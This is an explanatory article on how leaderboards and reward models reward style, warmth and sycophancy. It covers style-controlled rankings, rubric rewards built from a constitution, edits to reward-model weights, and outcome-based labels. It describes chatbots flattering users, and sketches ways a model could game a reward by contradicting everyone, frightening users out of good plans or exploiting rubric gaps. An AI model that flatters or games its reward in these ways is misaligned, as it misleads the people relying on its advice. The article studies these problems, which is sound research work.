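LMArena ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, so a chatbot can rank higher by sounding better, even if its answers are no better. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. When the group controlled for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text), the ranking changed.

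The correction adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *s* × difference in style

The regression estimates every chatbot's strength and the coefficient *s* together. Ranking chatbots by strength alone then predicts which would win if their responses had the same style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to include the number of emojis and the sentiment of the response, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

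*s* also reflects anything that tends to accompany the style. A chatbot may sound cheerful when it has solved a problem and apologetic when it hasn't. Suppose positive responses have an advantage of 0.4 in log-odds, of which 0.1 comes from voters' taste for cheerfulness and 0.3 from better answers. If chatbot A is positive in 90% of its responses and chatbot B in 40%, the correction takes 0.2 off A's lead (0.5 × 0.4). Only 0.05 of that came from taste, and the other 0.15 came from better answers. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that positive sentiment may be correlated with quality.

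Sentiment also differs from tone. Even the warm criticism of the meal-kit plan would probably count as more negative than "Launch it", because losing money is bad news however kindly a chatbot puts it. Controlling for sentiment would therefore adjust for part of the verdict as well as the tone, which would help a chatbot that criticises plans whether they are good or bad.

People care about how a chatbot says something as well as what it says, so LMSYS doesn't treat style as merely an error. Readers who see the rankings with and without the correction can decide how much style should count.

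### A rubric can expose a reward for sycophancy

A leaderboard correction doesn't change the reward model that trains a chatbot. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replaced the usual reward model with a long marking scheme, or rubric. They started from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a document describing how the chatbot should behave. An Anthropic model turned it into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The experiments used 89 of them:

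reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

Developers can read each weight and change it, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

The researchers set the initial weights using three models: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each model scored a set of responses on the rubric, then read the whole constitution and ranked the same responses by how well they followed it. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted each model's rankings.

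The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy item got a positive weight when Gemma did the ranking. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Humans did none of the ranking, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't by itself remove the bias, even if the model has just been given instructions against it.

The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma liked sycophancy. The researchers estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, so the regression may have attributed another feature's effect to sycophancy. But a developer who trained a chatbot with those weights would still have rewarded sycophancy.

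Gaebler and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. They had each model write five reviews of a text, one to justify each rating from 1 to 5, and trained the model on the review with the highest reward. They then measured how much higher the trained model rated a text when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially reduced this gap in all three models. It also reduced the gap for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little.

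The second remedy was a sign constraint. The researchers refitted the weights so that good behaviours could never have negative weights and bad behaviours could never have positive ones. The rankings still determined how much each item mattered, but sycophancy could no longer count in a response's favour. This constraint is weaker than a penalty, because a weight that would have been positive may end up at zero, in which case flattery neither raises nor lowers the score. Adding the penalty to the constrained version reduced the gap in ratings much as before.

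### Measuring sycophancy without punishing warmth

The first version of the sycophancy item was based on signs such as praise. The researchers replaced it because praise can be deserved, and penalising it might have made the models colder without making their judgments more independent.

In the new version, a grader removes the user's opinion from the request and gets a fresh response from the same model. It then compares the verdicts, ratings and recommendations in the two responses, and is told to ignore differences in wording, tone and warmth. If the chatbot approves the plan when the meal-kit owner says "I love this plan" but criticises it when the owner gives no opinion, the approving response is sycophantic. A response that makes the same criticisms either way is not sycophantic, even if it is warm.

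The penalty also covers a second item, "performative independence", which measures whether a response moves away from the user's opinion. Without this item, a chatbot could avoid sycophancy by contradicting everyone.

This test detects only verdicts that depend on what the user wants to hear. A chatbot that approves of every business plan, regardless of who sends it or what they think of it, would pass. The grader also makes mistakes, which partly explains why some sensitivity to users' opinions remained after training. Because the researchers trained on a fixed set of responses, they couldn't show what would happen if a model had more freedom to exploit gaps in the rubric.

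A rubric can also keep out a bias if none of its items can represent it. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models they trained, but the rubric rewards passed on little of it, because the rubric measured whether a response treated people differently by gender but not which gender it favoured. A rubric with no item for pleasantness might keep out raters' dislike of bluntness in the same way. The dislike could still get in through other items if the grader marks blunt responses down for clarity or completeness.

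### Editing a reward model can remove too much

A developer who already has an ordinary reward model can try to edit it. Such a model turns each response into a long list of numbers, then computes a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only those final weights.

They first trained a small network to detect seven attributes in the list of numbers: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each attribute, they found the direction *C* in which the numbers tend to move as the attribute increases. They then subtracted some of that direction from the weights *w*:

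new *w* = *w* − λ × (*w* · *C*) / (*C* · *C*) × *C*

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. At λ = 1, the reward no longer correlates with the detected attribute. Smaller values of λ remove only part of the correlation, and larger values reverse its sign.

Warmth wasn't one of the seven attributes, but an invented example shows what could go wrong if it were. Suppose a reward model describes each response with two numbers, one for correctness and one for warmth, and gives them weights of 2 and 1. Warm responses in its data also tend to be more correct, so *C* is (0.5, 1). The full edit gives:

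(2, 1) − (2 / 1.25) × (0.5, 1) = (1.2, −0.6)

The corrected reward is uncorrelated with warmth only because it gives less weight to correctness and directly penalises warmth. If two responses are equally correct, the blunter one scores higher. A correction meant to stop a reward model from favouring warmth could therefore train an abrasive chatbot.

Liu and colleagues limited such damage by rejecting any edit that lowered the reward model's accuracy on a held-out set of preference pairs by more than two percentage points. For each new dataset, they chose to edit the attributes that most affected the scores, which they could identify without knowing which responses people preferred.

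They tested the method on five reward models. These are the average percentages of pairs in which the reward model favoured the right response:

| Test | Original | Best retraining method | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

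In RM-Bench-Hard, the better response has the plainer style. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including sycophancy and sentiment. Arena-StyleConflict has the largest gain, but it is the easiest to misread. In each of its 1,000 pairs, people voted for the shorter response over one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, so a higher score could mean better judgment or a new bias towards brevity. Even after the edits, the reward models did about as well as chance.

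The edits also affected chatbots trained with the reward models. A small Llama model responded sycophantically to about 11 of 100 test requests when trained with the original reward model, and to about 3 when trained with the edited one. Its average quality score barely differed (4.02 and 4.01 out of 10). An AI judge gave these marks, and the numbers are small, but there is no sign that the edit made the responses worse.

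A correction that helps one reward model can harm another. When the researchers always applied the sycophancy edit, accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard rose by 11 points for one reward model and fell by 0.7 for another. The second model also did slightly worse on the other two tests. Similarly, when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to penalize flattery, the models' choices moved further from people's.

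### Reward models only partly follow a stated taste in tone

People who want different tones don't need the same correction. A developer could let users state their preference and have the reward model take it into account. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can do this.

They invented 288 users with different combinations of values and tastes in style. The values came from a large international survey, and the tastes included preferences for warm or cold responses and for confident or tentative ones. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in the values they expressed, their style or both. Six models, including ordinary reward models and chatbots acting as judges, then picked the response they judged to suit each user.

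Even the best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given a user's full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and four about style. They were right more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant preferences. However, near-perfect scores were expected in that easier condition because the researchers had kept only material on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes there. The gap still suggests that models have trouble finding the relevant preference in a long profile. Accuracy was about three points lower for warmth than for the other styles.

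Without information about the user, the reward models tended to favour cold, formal responses, though only some showed a clear preference. These models wouldn't need a correction against warmth, and such a correction might make them worse.

The researchers also had the models choose between a response that matched the user's values and one that matched the user's preferred style. When not told which mattered more, the models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points on average. If models also favor style over accuracy, telling a chatbot that you like gentle feedback could make its feedback less accurate. The experiment didn't test this, because its questions concerned matters such as religion and family, which have no correct answer.

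A request for gentleness should change the reward for warm wording (*b*) but leave the reward for approval (*c*) at zero. The meal-kit owner who asks a chatbot to be kind still needs to know that each box loses a dollar. A stated preference also doesn't show what helps, because someone may ask for brutal honesty and then ignore it.

### Later outcomes could replace immediate ratings

Developers could ask the meal-kit owner a month later whether the advice had helped, or check whether the price had changed, and train the reward model on the result instead of on clicks made just after reading.

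Labels based on outcomes would probably differ from labels based on ratings. In both the study by Jacobsen and colleagues and *The RealHumanEval*, ratings only imperfectly predicted what people went on to do, but neither study trained a model on the outcomes.

Outcomes are also noisy, because the owner's decision depends on savings, family and many other things besides the response. Suppose 50% of owners correct their price after the blunt criticism and 55% after the warm one. A developer would need almost 1,600 owners per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many users would never report back, and those whose businesses had failed might be the least likely to.

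The developer must also choose the right outcome to reward. If the reward depends on whether users changed their plans, a chatbot could earn it by frightening people out of good ones. The reward has to depend on whether the plans got better, and somebody still has to judge that.

### Ignoring tone could make advice less useful

The main argument against removing tone from the reward is that people may not use advice that offends them. In the small experiment by Yeager and colleagues, adding an encouraging note to the same comments made pupils more likely to revise their essays. If that result holds up, a reward that excludes tone leaves out part of what makes feedback work.

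The evidence on chatbots, from Cox and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues, is weaker and mixed. Tone probably matters more to a struggling pupil, who may need encouragement to keep going, than to someone checking a spreadsheet, who may just want to find the mistake.

Ignoring tone could also make a chatbot abrasive, though not automatically. If two responses get the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged. But training makes blunt responses more likely when bluntness comes with something else that the reward favours, such as brevity. Suppose a short, blunt response scores 0.1 higher than a longer, kinder one. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training multiplies the odds of the blunt response over the kinder one by exp(1), or about 2.7. A reward for kindness would normally counteract this, but the correction has removed it.

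The cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were neutral rather than rude, but they had learned from neutral examples. A reward that ignores tone would not prevent a model from becoming rude.

### Tone can have its own score and weight

Developers can keep tone in the reward without letting it distort the score for substance. The rubric by Gaebler and colleagues has separate items for excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback. A single scale from soft to harsh wouldn't work, because a higher score would be better only until the feedback became too harsh.

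Here is how such a reward might treat the meal-kit plan, using invented scores and taking off half a point for each point of harshness or softness:

| Response | Substance | Excessive harshness | Excessive softness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm criticism | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Blunt criticism | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Blunt criticism with "I can't believe you didn't add this up" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
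| Warm approval | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The insult lowers the response's score by a point, but it still scores higher than the response that would ruin the owner. Their ranking would reverse only if the penalty for harshness rose above 1.5 per point. Anyone can see this trade-off and object to it, whereas in an ordinary reward model it is hidden among billions of numbers.

Scoring tone and substance separately doesn't help if tone still affects the substance score. AI judges may have this problem too, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they favor flattery. A developer can check by having a grader score the same criticism in warm and blunt wording. If the substance scores differ, the grader is counting tone in both scores.

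Developers still have to choose the weights, and Gaebler and colleagues point out that a readable reward doesn't determine whose priorities it should follow. Outcomes can inform that choice. Suppose an experiment finds that adding "Charge $15" to a criticism raises the share of owners who fix their price by 20 percentage points, while adding a friendly opening raises it by 5. The friendly opening should then get about a quarter as much reward as the remedy. If the opening has no effect, a developer can still reward it for being pleasant, but shouldn't count it as helpful.
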